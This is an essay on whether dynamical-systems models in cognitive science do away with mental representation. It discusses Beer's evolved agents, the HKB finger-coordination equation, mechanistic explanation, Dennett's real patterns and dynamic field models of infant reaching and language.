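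Seth Bullock (2003) asked how a dynamical analysis would reveal a representation if an agent did have one. This matters because failing to find a representation is good evidence of its absence only if the analysis would have found one. If Beer's methods would describe any network as bundles of paths and regions of state space, the absence of representations from his description could just reflect the methods.

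In *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (2012), Marco Mirolli defined representing as standing in for something and looked for representations in agents that did a similar task. He found none in his first experiment, but agents without any internal state could also do the task well. This weakens the conclusion one can draw from Beer's result, since evolution is unlikely to produce a memory in an agent that doesn't need one. When Mirolli made the task harder, he found internal states that qualified as representations. So the result of such a search depends on what the agent has to do.

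Beer had partly anticipated this. He accepted that the task isn't fully representation-hungry, because the falling object is always in view, and said he was extending the approach to tasks that require short-term memory.

### Knowing that one has made a mistake

Clark's main objection concerns people. He imagines a child playing a video game version of the task, who makes a wrong move, knows at once that it is wrong, and can't correct it in time. He also describes someone who reads a sign saying not to flush a broken toilet, understands it, and flushes anyway. In both cases, the person's behaviour doesn't match what they know.

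Beer's agent can't make this sort of mistake. A single network produces its behaviour, and there is no further fact about what it took the object to be. Clark suspects that describing the child requires treating some causes of action differently, because they affect what the child thinks as well as where the hand goes. The natural way to do this is to say that one process represents the goal and another overrides it. The mistake is then more than a failed response, because the child can represent the object correctly and still act wrongly, or represent it wrongly and act appropriately by luck.

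A dynamicist could model the child as two coupled systems, one that controls the hand and one that controls what the child says about the game. This seems possible, and Clark agrees that we need a framework that can describe how such processes interact. But to explain why the child says "oops", the model would have to link the second system to the shape on the screen even while the hand does the wrong thing. That link would be much closer to representation than anything in Beer's agent. Clark admits that he may seem to be unfairly changing the test, from tasks with absent targets to mistakes that the agent can recognise. The new test is still fair, because people do recognise their own mistakes.

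Manuel de Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, agree with Beer that the agent has no internal representations, but they think he was wrong to assume that this leaves no place for concepts like knowledge and meaning. In their view, these belong to the agent and its surroundings together. They point out that Beer himself has to describe the agent as a circle catcher. Someone with only the 16 equations would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to see that the agent's activity served to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

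This is a good point against the no-extras claim, but it doesn't show that the agent represents anything. We can describe what an agent's behaviour achieves without claiming that anything inside it stands for the goal. Here the goal came from Beer's scoring rule, just as the calculator's job came from its designer.

### One agent, two kinds of mathematics

Beer later worked with Paul Williams on a task that requires memory. Two objects of different sizes fall one after the other, and the agent should catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone by the time the second arrives, so something has to preserve its size. Beer and Williams published their analysis in 2015. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes the aim of that analysis as looking at the same agent through two mathematical "lenses".

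Information theory measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the first object could be any of four equally likely sizes, learning its size provides two bits of information. A neuron that is active after the two larger sizes and inactive after the two smaller ones carries one bit about the size. A neuron that behaves the same way after all four carries none. Beer and Williams measured this for each neuron at each moment, so they could trace how information about the first object moved through the network and where it was when the second object appeared.

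In dynamical terms, the agent's state moves towards the same attractor early in the second object's fall, whatever the objects' sizes. Later a bifurcation produces two attractors, and the paths separate into a group that ends in catching and a group that ends in avoiding. The information one neuron carries about the objects' relative sizes peaks at about the time when these groups are furthest apart.

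The two descriptions are compatible, but neither is just a simplified version of the other. A path through state space describes a single trial. The information a neuron carries about the first object's size has to be determined from many trials, because it depends on how the neuron would have behaved if the object had been another size.

By the definition of representation used here, a state that preserves the first object's size and then helps determine the response to the second is a representation, because it stands in for something absent and the agent uses it that way. Dynamicists can accept this and describe the state as a position in state space, but they can't say that nothing in the agent stands in for the first object. It is less clear whether the stand-in has to be inside the network. Beer reports that some of the evolved strategies relied heavily on the body. An agent could,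 for instance, stop in a different place after each size of object, so that its position on the floor records the size.

### What the modeller holds still

The philosophers Naftali Weinberger and Colin Allen use these agents to criticise van Gelder's reasoning about the governor. Van Gelder had argued that because the governor works smoothly and its parts all influence one another at the same time, any division of what it does into steps would be arbitrary. Weinberger and Allen point out that smoothness and feedback are features of the equations, and that they don't settle some of the choices anyone building a dynamical model has to make.

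An analyst can choose which quantities to hold constant. The equation for the governor's arms treats the spindle's speed as fixed, although it changes as the valve moves. Beer similarly held the falling object still when he analysed his circle-catching agent. Beer and Williams call this method a quasistatic approximation. It replaces a continuous process with a series of snapshots, each with its own attractors, and so separates the agent from its surroundings, although the equations could equally well describe them as one system.

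An agent's attractors, found by holding its inputs constant, can show that a process has natural stages. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, when the answer could change without warning. One successful agent had only three neurons. The researchers found its attractors, then recorded the state of its neurons just after each smell and each reward or punishment. The states fell into separate clusters, and the agent moved between them in two cycles, one for each way of pairing smells with food. The researchers could therefore summarise its behaviour as a finite-state machine.

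Every neuron in this agent changes smoothly and influences the others, but the division into states isn't arbitrary, because it reflects how the network moves between its attractors. Van Gelder may still be right that the governor has no such stages, since it has only one attractor at normal speeds. But its smoothness and feedback don't establish this, because the learning agent has both.

Weinberger and Allen's argument implies that a smooth equation doesn't show that a system lacks discrete states, and that a finite-state description doesn't show that it contains symbols. Researchers have to study how each system does its task to work out what kind of description suits it.

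### What researchers mean by the word

Luis Favela and Edouard Machery sent a few thousand philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and other cognitive scientists a survey on how they use the word "representation", and about 800 replied. They described the study in a podcast, Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* The survey described imaginary experiments, such as one in which part of someone's brain becomes active when they see pictures of faces. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the activity was about the faces, carried information about them or represented them.

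Favela and Machery varied three features of the neural activity they described: whether it was in a few neurons or a large network, how reliably the stimulus caused it, and whether the rest of the brain used it. Respondents often chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is unclear, because applying it seems to commit researchers to little about these features.

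Favela and Machery also concluded that the concept of representation is confused. Respondents were very reluctant to say that the brain misrepresents something, even when an area that normally responds to faces responds to a house. Favela and Machery inferred that neuroscientists don't distinguish between representations, such as maps, which can be wrong, and natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't be wrong about it. Hutto and Myin's argument depends on this distinction.

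The results don't show that the concept of representation is useless. Favela favours dropping it, as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. Machery is more interested in whether vagueness could be useful. Biologists in different fields use the word "gene" in different ways, and this may help them work together.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, thinks people may use the word "representation" confidently in ways Favela and Machery's survey didn't test. A rating near the middle could also mean that the description left out something the respondent wanted to know. Ben Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, adds that wide use of a concept isn't evidence that researchers share a doctrine about it.

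John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the survey missed the real subject. He says most intelligent behaviour involves no representation; an arctic fox, for example, can live on ice without thinking about what ice is. People, however, can think about black holes or imagine places that don't exist, and he considers this ability something science has to explain, not an explanation of other behaviour. He told Middlebrooks that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations exist, because diseases such as Alzheimer's can selectively destroy them. He thinks neuroscientists mean something quite different by "representation" when they apply the word to neurons whose activity correlates with a stimulus.

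### Which disagreements are about words

We can test whether a dispute is only verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the word "representation", the dispute over the governor mostly disappears. Van Gelder, Bechtel and Ramsey could all accept the same account of the arms, the valve and the flywheel. Bechtel calls the arm angle a representation because something uses it, and Ramsey thinks a representation must do a more distinctive job, but they expect the governor to behave the same way.

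Beer warns that if "representation" means only an internal state that correlates with something, no evidence could refute the claim that minds contain representations. Others have proposed broadening the word to include the states that dynamicists study, arguing that everyone already accepts internal states that carry information. Chemero, in *Dynamical explanation and mental representations* (2001), disputes that dynamicists accept such states. If he is right, agreeing on a broad definition would not be enough to settle the matter.

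Hutto and Myin's objection is partly about words, since they reserve "content" for what can be true or false. But even if everyone used the word that way, we would still need to explain how creatures that only keep track of things could give rise to creatures that make true and false claims. We probably can't do that by studying simple agents alone.

Some questions don't depend on the word "representation", such as whether anything in the size-comparing agent preserves the first object's size after the object has gone. To test this, researchers could wait until the first object has gone and then, before the second appears, alter the state that seems to preserve the size. If the agent then treated the second object as though the first had been larger, that would be strong evidence that the state serves as a record of the first object's size.

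Experiments could also address Clark's question about known mistakes. Researchers could evolve an agent with a second output, controlled separately from its movement, that signals "circle" or "diamond". If the signal was sometimes right when the body went the wrong way, the agent's judgement would be separable from its action, unlike in Beer's circle catcher. Researchers could then use Beer's methods to find what in the network produced this separation.

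## Whether an equation explains behaviour or only describes it

Beer could write down every equation of his circle catcher because he built it. Researchers who study people have to measure behaviour and then look for an equation that fits it. A critic can then ask whether the equation explains the behaviour or only describes it. The standard test case is a model of two wagging fingers.

### Two fingers and one number

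If you wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, one finger bends while the other straightens, which researchers call the anti-phase pattern. If you keep speeding up, your fingers will at some point slip into the in-phase pattern, in which they swing inwards and outwards together, using the same muscles in both hands at once. Slowing down again doesn't bring back the anti-phase pattern. If you start in phase, you stay in phase at any speed.

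The movement scientist Scott Kelso reported this switch in the early 1980s. *Dynamics governs switching among pattern* (Kelso, Scholz and Schoner, 1988) describes a later experiment in which a metronome set the pace for ten cycles and then went silent, and people carried on at the same pace.

A single number can describe both patterns. Let φ be the relative phase, meaning how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers are in phase and π, or half a cycle, when they are in anti-phase. Kelso (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, written with the physicist Hermann Haken and H. Bunz, proposed what researchers now call the Haken-Kelso-Bunz or HKB model:

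dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive. The a term alone would always bring the fingers into phase, while the b term alone would make both patterns equally stable. The ratio b/a is large for slow movements and falls as the fingers speed up.

To find out when the anti-phase pattern is stable, suppose the fingers are slightly off it, with φ = π + δ. Then sin φ is about −δ and sin 2φ is about 2δ, which gives

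dδ/dt = (a − 4b) δ

The error δ shrinks if 4b is larger than a and grows if 4b is smaller, so the anti-phase pattern is an attractor only while b/a is above 1/4. Near φ = 0 the same steps give dδ/dt = −(a + 4b) δ, so δ always shrinks and the in-phase pattern is stable at every speed. This also accounts for the hysteresis. When someone slows down after the switch, the anti-phase attractor reappears, but their fingers are already moving in phase, and they stay that way because that pattern is still stable.

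The equation also determines how large an error the anti-phase pattern can survive. The boundary lies where cos φ = −a/(4b), and beyond it the fingers slide into phase. Finally, if small random kicks of constant strength disturb the fingers, φ wobbles around π by an amount proportional to 1/√(4b − a). With a set to 1:

| b/a | Time for a small error to halve | Largest error the pattern survives | Size of the wobble, compared with the first row |
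|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 76° | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 60° | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 34° | 3.9 |
| 0.26 | 17 | 16° | 8.7 |

### Predictions nobody had built in

According to *Coordination Dynamics*, a review of the model's later extensions, the model's makers built it to have two stable patterns, a sudden switch and hysteresis. So reproducing these is weak evidence for it. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, agree that a model has little value if it reproduces only what was built into it. The last three columns of the table offer a better test, because their contents follow from the equation without having been built into it.

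Experimenters disturbed people's movements at different speeds and measured how long the anti-phase pattern took to recover. Recovery slowed as the switch approached. The relative phase φ also varied more, and people sometimes switched before the critical speed, as expected if random fluctuations can push φ over a boundary that is moving closer. Fuchs and Kelso report that the measurements agreed with the theory in detail.

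They contrast this with the idea that the brain stores a program for each pattern and switches programs at a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. A gearbox doesn't become unstable in second gear just before it shifts into third. A defender of this idea could add that a program runs less reliably at high speed, but would then have to explain why the anti-phase program deteriorates so much more than the in-phase one. In the equation, the in-phase pattern's recovery rate falls only from 5 to about 2 between the top and bottom rows of the table, while the anti-phase rate falls from 3 to 0.04.

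Another prediction concerns limbs that would swing at different speeds on their own, such as an arm and a leg. Modellers add a constant, d, to the right-hand side for this difference, which moves the anti-phase resting point from π to about π + d/(4b − a). With a = 1 and d = 0.1, the limbs are about 2 degrees off exact anti-phase when b is 1 and about 6 degrees off when b is 0.5. Since b falls as the limbs speed up, an arm and a leg should drift further out of step at higher speeds and usually slip in the same direction when they switch, and experiments found this too.

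Kelso is not a neutral judge of his own model, but Riley and Holden also credit it with many subtle predictions that experiments later confirmed.

### The objection

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers would have said that the HKB equation explains which pattern the fingers end up in. On the covering-law account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the starting conditions. Given a speed and a starting phase, we can deduce the pattern from the equation.

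We can often predict things we don't understand. Someone who has recorded the tides at a port for long enough can predict next Tuesday's high tide without knowing about the moon's gravity.

Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience therefore want mechanistic explanations, which identify the parts that produce a phenomenon, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism responsible, and its equations to causal relations among them. Otherwise, in their view, it only redescribes the phenomenon. They examine the HKB model, among others.

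The equation doesn't seem to meet the condition. Both φ and b/a describe the movement of the fingers, which is what we wanted to explain. Neither refers to a nerve, a muscle or a region of the brain. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, follows an earlier argument of Craver's to show why this is a problem. Someone who knows why a regularity holds also knows when it will stop holding. The HKB equation works for any pair of things that behave like suitably coupled oscillators, but we can't learn from it which pairs do. If a surgeon cut the fibres that join the two halves of someone's brain, for example, we would have to measure a and b again, because the equation has no variable for those fibres.

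### Newton or Kepler?

Van Gelder argued in 1998 that dynamical models of thinking are of the same kind as astronomers' dynamical models of the planets, which he said clearly explain how the planets move. He accepted that some dynamical models are only curves fitted to data, and said these are bad models, but not because they are dynamical.

Newton's theory is a good answer to anyone who thinks that equations as such can't explain. It is a weaker answer to Kaplan and Craver, because it arguably satisfies their condition. Its variables are the positions and momenta of the solar system's parts, the sun and planets, and its equations describe how each part pulls on the others. Newton did not give a mechanism for gravity itself.

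Kepler's third law is a closer match for the HKB model. The square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, so a planet four times as far away as the earth has a year eight times as long. Jupiter's moons follow the same rule with a different constant, and Kepler's law does not explain the difference. Newton's theory does, because in it the constant depends on the mass of the central body.

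Kelso and his colleagues did take a step from Kepler towards Newton. They wrote an equation for each finger as an oscillator that returns to its normal swing after a disturbance, added a coupling between the two, and derived the equation for φ from these. In the derivation, b falls and a rises as the fingers' swing gets smaller. *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, a mathematical treatment of the model, lists among the experimental findings that people make smaller movements as they speed up. Speed therefore matters because moving faster shrinks the swing, which lowers b/a, and below a certain size of swing the anti-phase pattern is no longer stable.

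But the modellers chose the coupling because it leads to the right equation for φ. The obvious guess, something like a spring joining the two fingers, doesn't produce that equation, and Fuchs and Kelso concede that none of the couplings that do is very intuitive. The derivation also doesn't connect the coupling to any particular nerves. Parts of the brain are evidently involved, since *Multistability and metastability* describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses to movement areas set off a switch between patterns.

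### Why different things behave alike

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, treat dynamical explanation as distinct from mechanistic explanation. On their view, the HKB equation does more than summarise past observations, because it supports counterfactuals. We can use it to work out what the fingers would do at an untested speed or after an untested push.

Kepler's law also supports counterfactuals, so supporting them won't satisfy a critic who wants to know why a law holds. Chemero and Silberstein make a better case with their example, a version of the HKB model for two people. When two people move while watching each other, they show the same kinds of pattern as one person's two hands, although no nerve joins one person's hand to the other's. A complete account of the pathways between your own hands would therefore not explain why you and a friend coordinate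 in the same way. An explanation of why such different systems behave alike has to include something they share, which is the form of the coupling that the equation describes.

This seems to explain the likeness, but not why either pair is coupled in this way. We expect the pattern to disappear if the two people shut their eyes, because we know that sight couples them, and the equation doesn't include that fact. A moderate mechanist could accept both points and say that the two explanations answer different questions. Kaplan and Craver can't easily do so, because they claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, according to Ross, who argues against this view.

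### Equations that describe mechanisms

In *The Varieties of Dynamicism*, Zednik (2009) argues that both sides are wrong to treat the finger model as typical. Differential equations, like English, can be used to state a law or to describe a machine, depending on what the variables refer to. Zednik sorts dynamical research into three families, and only Kelso's fits the usual picture of laws without parts. A well-known model of how infants reach for hidden toys has separate terms for the scene, the cue and the memory of earlier reaches. Beer's analysis of his circle catcher divides the whole system into the agent and its surroundings and shows how each affects the other. Both break a behaviour down into the contributions of working parts, as mechanists do.

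One of the parts in Beer's case lies outside the agent. Zednik argues that Craver's own rule allows this, since it includes in a mechanism whatever is relevant to the phenomenon being explained. Bechtel disagrees about mental phenomena and would keep their mechanisms inside the head. If Zednik is right, someone can accept the whole case for embodied cognition and still give mechanistic explanations.

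Mechanists need equations too. Certain nerve cells of the fruit fly copy a gene into RNA and use the RNA to make a protein called PER, which then holds back the production of more RNA. The amounts of RNA and PER rise and fall about once a day, which helps the fly keep time. But nobody could tell from a diagram of the parts whether this rhythm would continue or die out. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter wrote equations for the loop and showed that the rhythm can continue.

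Zednik's distinction also weakens an argument against representation. Kelso says the HKB model makes it unnecessary to suppose that the brain has a switching mechanism, and one could say the same about representations, since the equation contains none. But as Zednik points out, the model is compatible with a neural switching mechanism. The equation leaves out both representations and nerves because it describes only the movement. A model with working parts is a better place to look for representations, because researchers can ask whether one part produces a state that another part uses as a stand-in for something else.

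### What perfect prediction would miss

Suppose someone had equations that met Kaplan and Craver's condition and never made a wrong prediction. According to the no-extras claim, these equations would leave nothing about behaviour for beliefs, goals or representations to explain. Dennett questioned this in his 1981 essay *True Believers*.

Dennett imagined Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the particles involved, and who have never thought of people as believing or wanting anything. They watch a stockbroker order shares in General Motors by telephone, and they predict each movement of the fingers and each vibration of the vocal cords. But he argued that they miss the fact that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, using different words or finger movements, with the same effect on the market. These alternatives have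 little in common physically, but they are all orders for the shares.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman answers the phone, and it is clear from her half of the conversation that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by tracking an enormous number of particles, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

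*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that the Martians have missed a fact, not just a convenient shortcut, because a pattern exists if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, a picture of 900 dots might alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, except that nine dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while stating the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions takes little more than 90, so the pattern is real even though the rule is sometimes wrong. Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, where someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in 400 steps without working out a single cell, provided nothing gets in its way.

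The Martians could use their physics to work out correctly what would have happened if the broker had written a letter instead, so the thought experiment doesn't show that physics leaves any event out. But they would have to work out each alternative separately, and their explanation would be incomplete because they couldn't say what the alternatives that lead to the same result have in common.

### The dynamicist's patterns

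A dynamicist can agree with all of this, because relative phase is also a pattern that the Martians would miss. A camera that records φ a hundred times a second for a minute produces 6,000 numbers. The HKB equation, with values for a and b, a starting point and the small deviations, describes them much more briefly. Van Gelder always placed his hypothesis at the highest relevant level, well above particles. Dennett's argument therefore shows that physics could fix everything a person does and still not be enough to explain it, but this does not count against the claim that dynamical models are the best ones.

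It remains open whether dynamical variables can capture the same patterns as beliefs and goals. The finger experiments contain a test. Kelso, Scholz and Schoner also studied people who switched patterns on purpose, and modelled the intention as an extra term that pulls φ towards the intended pattern. The experimenter could ask for the switch in English, in Finnish if the person speaks it, or by a nod they have agreed on beforehand. These signals look and sound very different, but the equation needs the same extra term each time because they all mean the same thing to the person.

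The dynamicist can enlarge the model to include the person's understanding of language. All these signals might then lead to the same attractor, which would exert the pull on φ. This seems a reasonable model, but the attractor would concern a pattern that the fingers aren't yet making, and it would guide them towards it. That makes it a good candidate for a representation by the definition used here. The dynamicist would have captured the pattern by describing the representation in dynamical terms, which supports the modelling claim and counts against the no-extras claim.

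### What each side has to show

Defenders of the no-extras claim can't rest it on the covering-law sense of explanation alone. In that sense, the circuit equations of the miswired calculator explain why it shows 14, since we can deduce the 14 from them, but the no-extras claim then amounts to little more than the claim that behaviour obeys physics. Defenders need a stronger sense, such as the mechanistic one, and then they have to examine the mechanism and show that none of its parts stands in for anything. Beer came close to doing this for an agent with 14 neurons, but nobody has done it for a person following an instruction.

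Opponents of the dynamical view often borrow Kaplan and Craver's objection, but it can also apply to their own models. Zednik remarks that computational modellers usually say they hope to match the steps in their models to structures in the brain but rarely try. A diagram with boxes for "belief" and "goal" is no more a mechanism than the HKB equation is. So those who defend beliefs and representations mostly need Dennett's sense of explanation, in which a description explains by capturing a pattern that others miss. To use it, they need specific cases where dynamical models either miss the pattern or capture it only by including a state that functions as a representation. The finger model can't supply such a case unless the person is asked to switch between movement patterns.

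## Memory, imagination and language as tests of the dynamical view

When two wagging fingers stop, their relative phase no longer has a value, and when they start again the new phase need not continue from the old one. Plans, percepts and memories also come and go, so a quantity that always has exactly one value and changes smoothly is a poor model of them. Schöner (2008), in *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition*, treats this as the main obstacle to extending dynamics beyond the control of movement.

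An experiment on vision shows what such a model has to capture. Four spots sit at the corners of an imaginary rectangle, and the brighter pair alternates between the two diagonals. People see the spots jump either sideways or up and down, never both at once. They tend to see up-and-down motion when the rectangle is flat and sideways motion when it is tall. If the rectangle slowly changes shape, viewers tend to keep seeing the direction they began with, an effect called hysteresis. Howard Hock and a colleague then weakened the flicker for a single frame partway through, and the impression of motion vanished on only some trials. The hysteresis disappeared only on those trials, although the display was the same on all of them. So the history was stored in the percept itself.

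### Reaching for the wrong place

Schöner and his colleagues developed their answer for a well-known mistake that infants make. In Jean Piaget's version of the test, an experimenter hides a toy under one of two lids on a box, at place A, while the infant watches. After a short delay, the experimenter pushes the box towards the infant, who reaches for the lid. After four to six such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at B instead. Infants younger than about 12 months often reach for A again. Piaget thought they did not yet understand that the toy exists independently of their actions.

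Several findings are hard to reconcile with that reading. Young infants reach correctly if the delay is short. They also make the error when there is no toy and the experimenter only waves one of the lids, as Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues found in 1999. Infants who sat for the A trials and were then held upright for the B trials made far fewer errors, though their concept of an object was presumably the same in both postures.

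In *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), Thelen, Schöner, Christian Scheier and Smith therefore questioned whether the error reveals infants' concepts or any other static mental structure. They modelled how an infant settles on where to reach. Evelina Dineva later corrected some conceptual errors in the model, and the equations given here include her corrections.

### A field of possible reaches

Let φ be the direction of a reach, and let u(φ, t) be the activation for that direction at time t, meaning how close the infant is to reaching that way. The state of the system is then a whole curve over all directions, and it obeys

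τ ∂u/∂t = −u + h + ∫ w(φ − φ′) σ(u(φ′, t)) dφ′ + T(φ) + C(φ, t) + B(t) + M(φ, t)

The terms are as follows:

- **−u + h** returns the activation to a resting level h, which is below zero, when nothing else acts on it. The constant τ sets how quickly this happens.
- **The integral** adds up the effects of other directions. The function σ is close to 0 when activation is negative and close to 1 when it is positive, so only directions above zero have much effect. The weight w is positive for nearby directions and negative for distant ones.
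- **T**, the task input, comes from the two visible lids and is present throughout.
- **C**, the cue, comes from the toy or the waved lid. It acts on one place and stops when the experimenter stops.
- **B**, the boost, raises every direction equally while the box is within reach.
- **M** is a memory trace of earlier reaches.

The memory trace has its own, slower equation:

τ_M ∂M/∂t = −M + c σ(u)

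M changes only while some direction is above zero, so the trace grows where the infant is reaching and fades elsewhere.

Once activation for one direction rises above zero, it raises activation for nearby directions and lowers it for all those further away. This produces a single peak, which the modellers treat as the decision to reach in that direction.

### The error with two places

One can follow the model by hand if the curve is reduced to two points, A and B, with τ as the unit of time and h set to −5. The lids add 1 to both points, the cue adds 3 to one of them, and the box's arrival adds 5 to both. While a point is above zero, it adds 3 to itself and subtracts 6 from the other.

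A cue at B lifts B to −5 + 1 + 3 = −1, which is too low for a peak. During the delay, B sinks back towards −4. When the box arrives, both places start rising, and whichever crosses zero first suppresses the other. On the first A trial, what is left of the cue gives A a head start, so the infant reaches for A. Each such reach then adds to the memory trace there. Suppose the trace moves a fifth of the way towards a ceiling of 0.5 each time. On the first B trial, the trace favours A and the rest of the cue favours B:

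| Earlier reaches to A | Memory trace at A | Delay beyond which the infant errs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.8 |

With no delay, B wins in every row. Longer delays and more repetitions both make the error more likely, and more of one makes up for less of the other.

Raising the resting level from −5 to −3.5 models an older infant. The cue alone now takes B to 0.5, so B starts to excite itself. When the cue ends, B settles at −3.5 + 1 + 3 = 0.5 and stays there however long the delay lasts. B also keeps A so low that the box can't lift A above zero. This is the bistable memory from the single equation, but now it stores a location. According to Schöner, older infants are closer to this condition, either because their overall activation is higher or because the interaction between neurons has changed. On this account, infants can stop making the error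 without acquiring any new component.

### Predictions and data

The modellers already knew about the effects of delay, repetition and age, so reproducing them is weak evidence for the model. They also kept the trace constant between trials because experiments had shown that the length of the gap hardly matters.

Spontaneous errors are a better test. In simulations with random noise, the model sometimes reaches for B on an A trial. That reach strengthens the memory trace at B and weakens the one at A, which should make another such error more likely and the usual error on the B trials less likely. Dineva and Schöner found both effects in infants.

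In another test, without lids, experimenters buried a toy in a sandbox and smoothed the sand over so that nothing marked the place. On B trials, toddlers and even four-year-olds searched up to halfway from B towards A. In the model, a self-sustaining peak drifts towards the memory trace when no lid anchors it. If children either remembered B or fell back on A, their searches should have clustered at those two places. Children and adults who point to a remembered spot on a blank surface show a similar drift, towards places they had to remember earlier and away from visible landmarks. The drift is smaller and slower in older children and adults.

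The equation has no term for posture, so it is harder to credit it with explaining posture's effect. One could say that the trace is specific to the posture in which the reaches were made, so it has no effect once the infant is stood up. That is a natural extension, but it would have to be built into the model before it could count as a prediction.

### What the peaks are

Thelen and colleagues presented the model as an alternative to explaining the error by static mental structures. Schöner, a co-author, calls the model's peaks "units of representation".

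He explains the difference with the house fly, which chases other moving flies. If a speck appears on the right, the fly's motor system turns it right, and if the speck is on the left, it turns left. The turning force is zero when the speck is straight ahead, so flying towards the speck is an attractor. Two specks far apart produce two attractors, and the fly picks one. If the specks are close together, the attractors merge and the fly heads between them. Schöner says that the fly's neurons don't represent the direction of the speck, because the estimate exists only within the circuit that steers the flight, and no other process can use it. (Even the fly may do more than this. Researchers measured the turning force of tethered flies and used it to predict their steering, but the prediction failed once they had improved the apparatus. The fly apparently works out how the scene should move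 when it turns and treats other motion differently, which is close to having an emulator.)

A peak in the field differs because it can outlast the input that caused it. Schöner requires a representation to be linked to the senses and to movement, and to stay effective when that link is broken. The older infant's peak meets both conditions. It also meets the definition used here, since it preserves which lid the experimenter waved and then determines where the infant reaches. In the younger infant, the fading remnant of the cue does this poorly. The memory trace is a more doubtful case because it biases the next reach, but no process uses it as a record of where the toy was, so "habit" describes it better.

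Thelen and colleagues may still be right that the A-not-B error reveals little about infants' concepts. An infant who remembers a place for a few seconds may have no idea that an object can exist unseen. The older infant's success requires a much simpler representation than Piaget had in mind, and that representation is a state of a dynamical system.

Schöner (2019), in *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, argues that attractor states of neural populations represent mental states. People move their eyes about three times a second, so new visual input arrives roughly every 300 milliseconds, yet their perceptions and thoughts last much longer. Activity in groups of neurons changes over 100 to 350 milliseconds. To last for seconds, it needs excitation from within the group to stop it decaying, and inhibition to protect it from competing activity.

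### Judging a reach without making it

Imagining an action seems to require a mental representation of it. Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2000), in *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction*, chose this case because others had called such tasks "representation-hungry". They asked people holding a rod whether they thought they could reach a distant object with it. In the fuller report, *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002), the rods got steadily longer or steadily shorter from one trial to the next. The answers agreed with the researchers' dynamical model, which extended Betty Tuller and colleagues' (1994) model of how listeners classify speech sounds.

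In its simplest form, Tuller's model is the bistable equation dx/dt = x − x³ + I. Let positive x mean "yes, I could reach it" and negative x mean "no", and let I increase with the length of the rod. As an invented example, suppose I is zero for an 80 cm rod and grows by 0.2 for every extra 10 cm. Someone who starts with short rods says "no" until the rods reach 100 cm, where I is 0.4 and the "no" state has disappeared, while someone who starts with long rods says "yes" until the rods are down to 60 cm. The answer for a 90 cm rod therefore depends on which rods came before it. Tuller's listeners sometimes switched early instead of late, and the full model allows for this by letting the parameter shift during a series. Van Rooij and colleagues accordingly write of basins of attraction that evolve.

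The results count against a rule that compares the rod's length with a fixed minimum, because such a rule can't produce these effects of order. They are still compatible with representation, since someone who estimated the reach in their head, and was reluctant to change an answer they had just given, would also say "no" for longer on the way up. The model takes I as given, but I has to combine the length of the rod, the length of the arm and the distance to the object, and the question was whether people represent anything to combine them. As with the finger model, the equation describes the pattern of responses but not the parts that produce it.

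The task may also require less internal representation than it seems to. The rod is in the person's hand and the object is in view, so a follower of Gibson could say that people simply perceive whether the object is within reach. In a harder version, the experimenter would take the rod away and later ask whether it would have reached a new object. Anyone who answered well would have kept some internal stand-in for the rod.

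### A phrase about four things

Port wrote in 2002 that nobody understood how a plausible neural model that changes continuously could carry out ordered operations on symbols. Sabinasz, Richter and Schöner (2023), in *Neural dynamic foundations of a theory of higher cognition*, built such a model for part of language. Given a scene and a sentence about a blue ball approaching a big tree that has a lake to its right and a house to its left, the model finds the things the sentence describes.

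Descriptions of this kind raise two problems that the linguist Ray Jackendoff had pointed out. In "the small tree to the left of the big tree", the network has to distinguish two trees although the same concept applies to both. If someone mentions a tree left of a lake that is left of a house, the network has to give the same lake a different role in each of two relations.

The model solves both with an index, a label from 1 to 4. Each concept has four copies, one per label, and concepts with the same label belong to the same thing:

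| Label | Object | Property | Part in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball | blue | does the approaching |
| 2 | tree | big | approached; left of 3 and right of 4 |
| 3 | lake | none | the tree is to its left |
| 4 | house | none | the tree is to its right |

A second tree would get a different label. If the lake and the tree exchanged labels, the same fields would hold "the big lake to the left of the tree". The pattern consists of peaks, each at a fixed place in a field, and nothing moves through the network as a word moves through a computer's memory.

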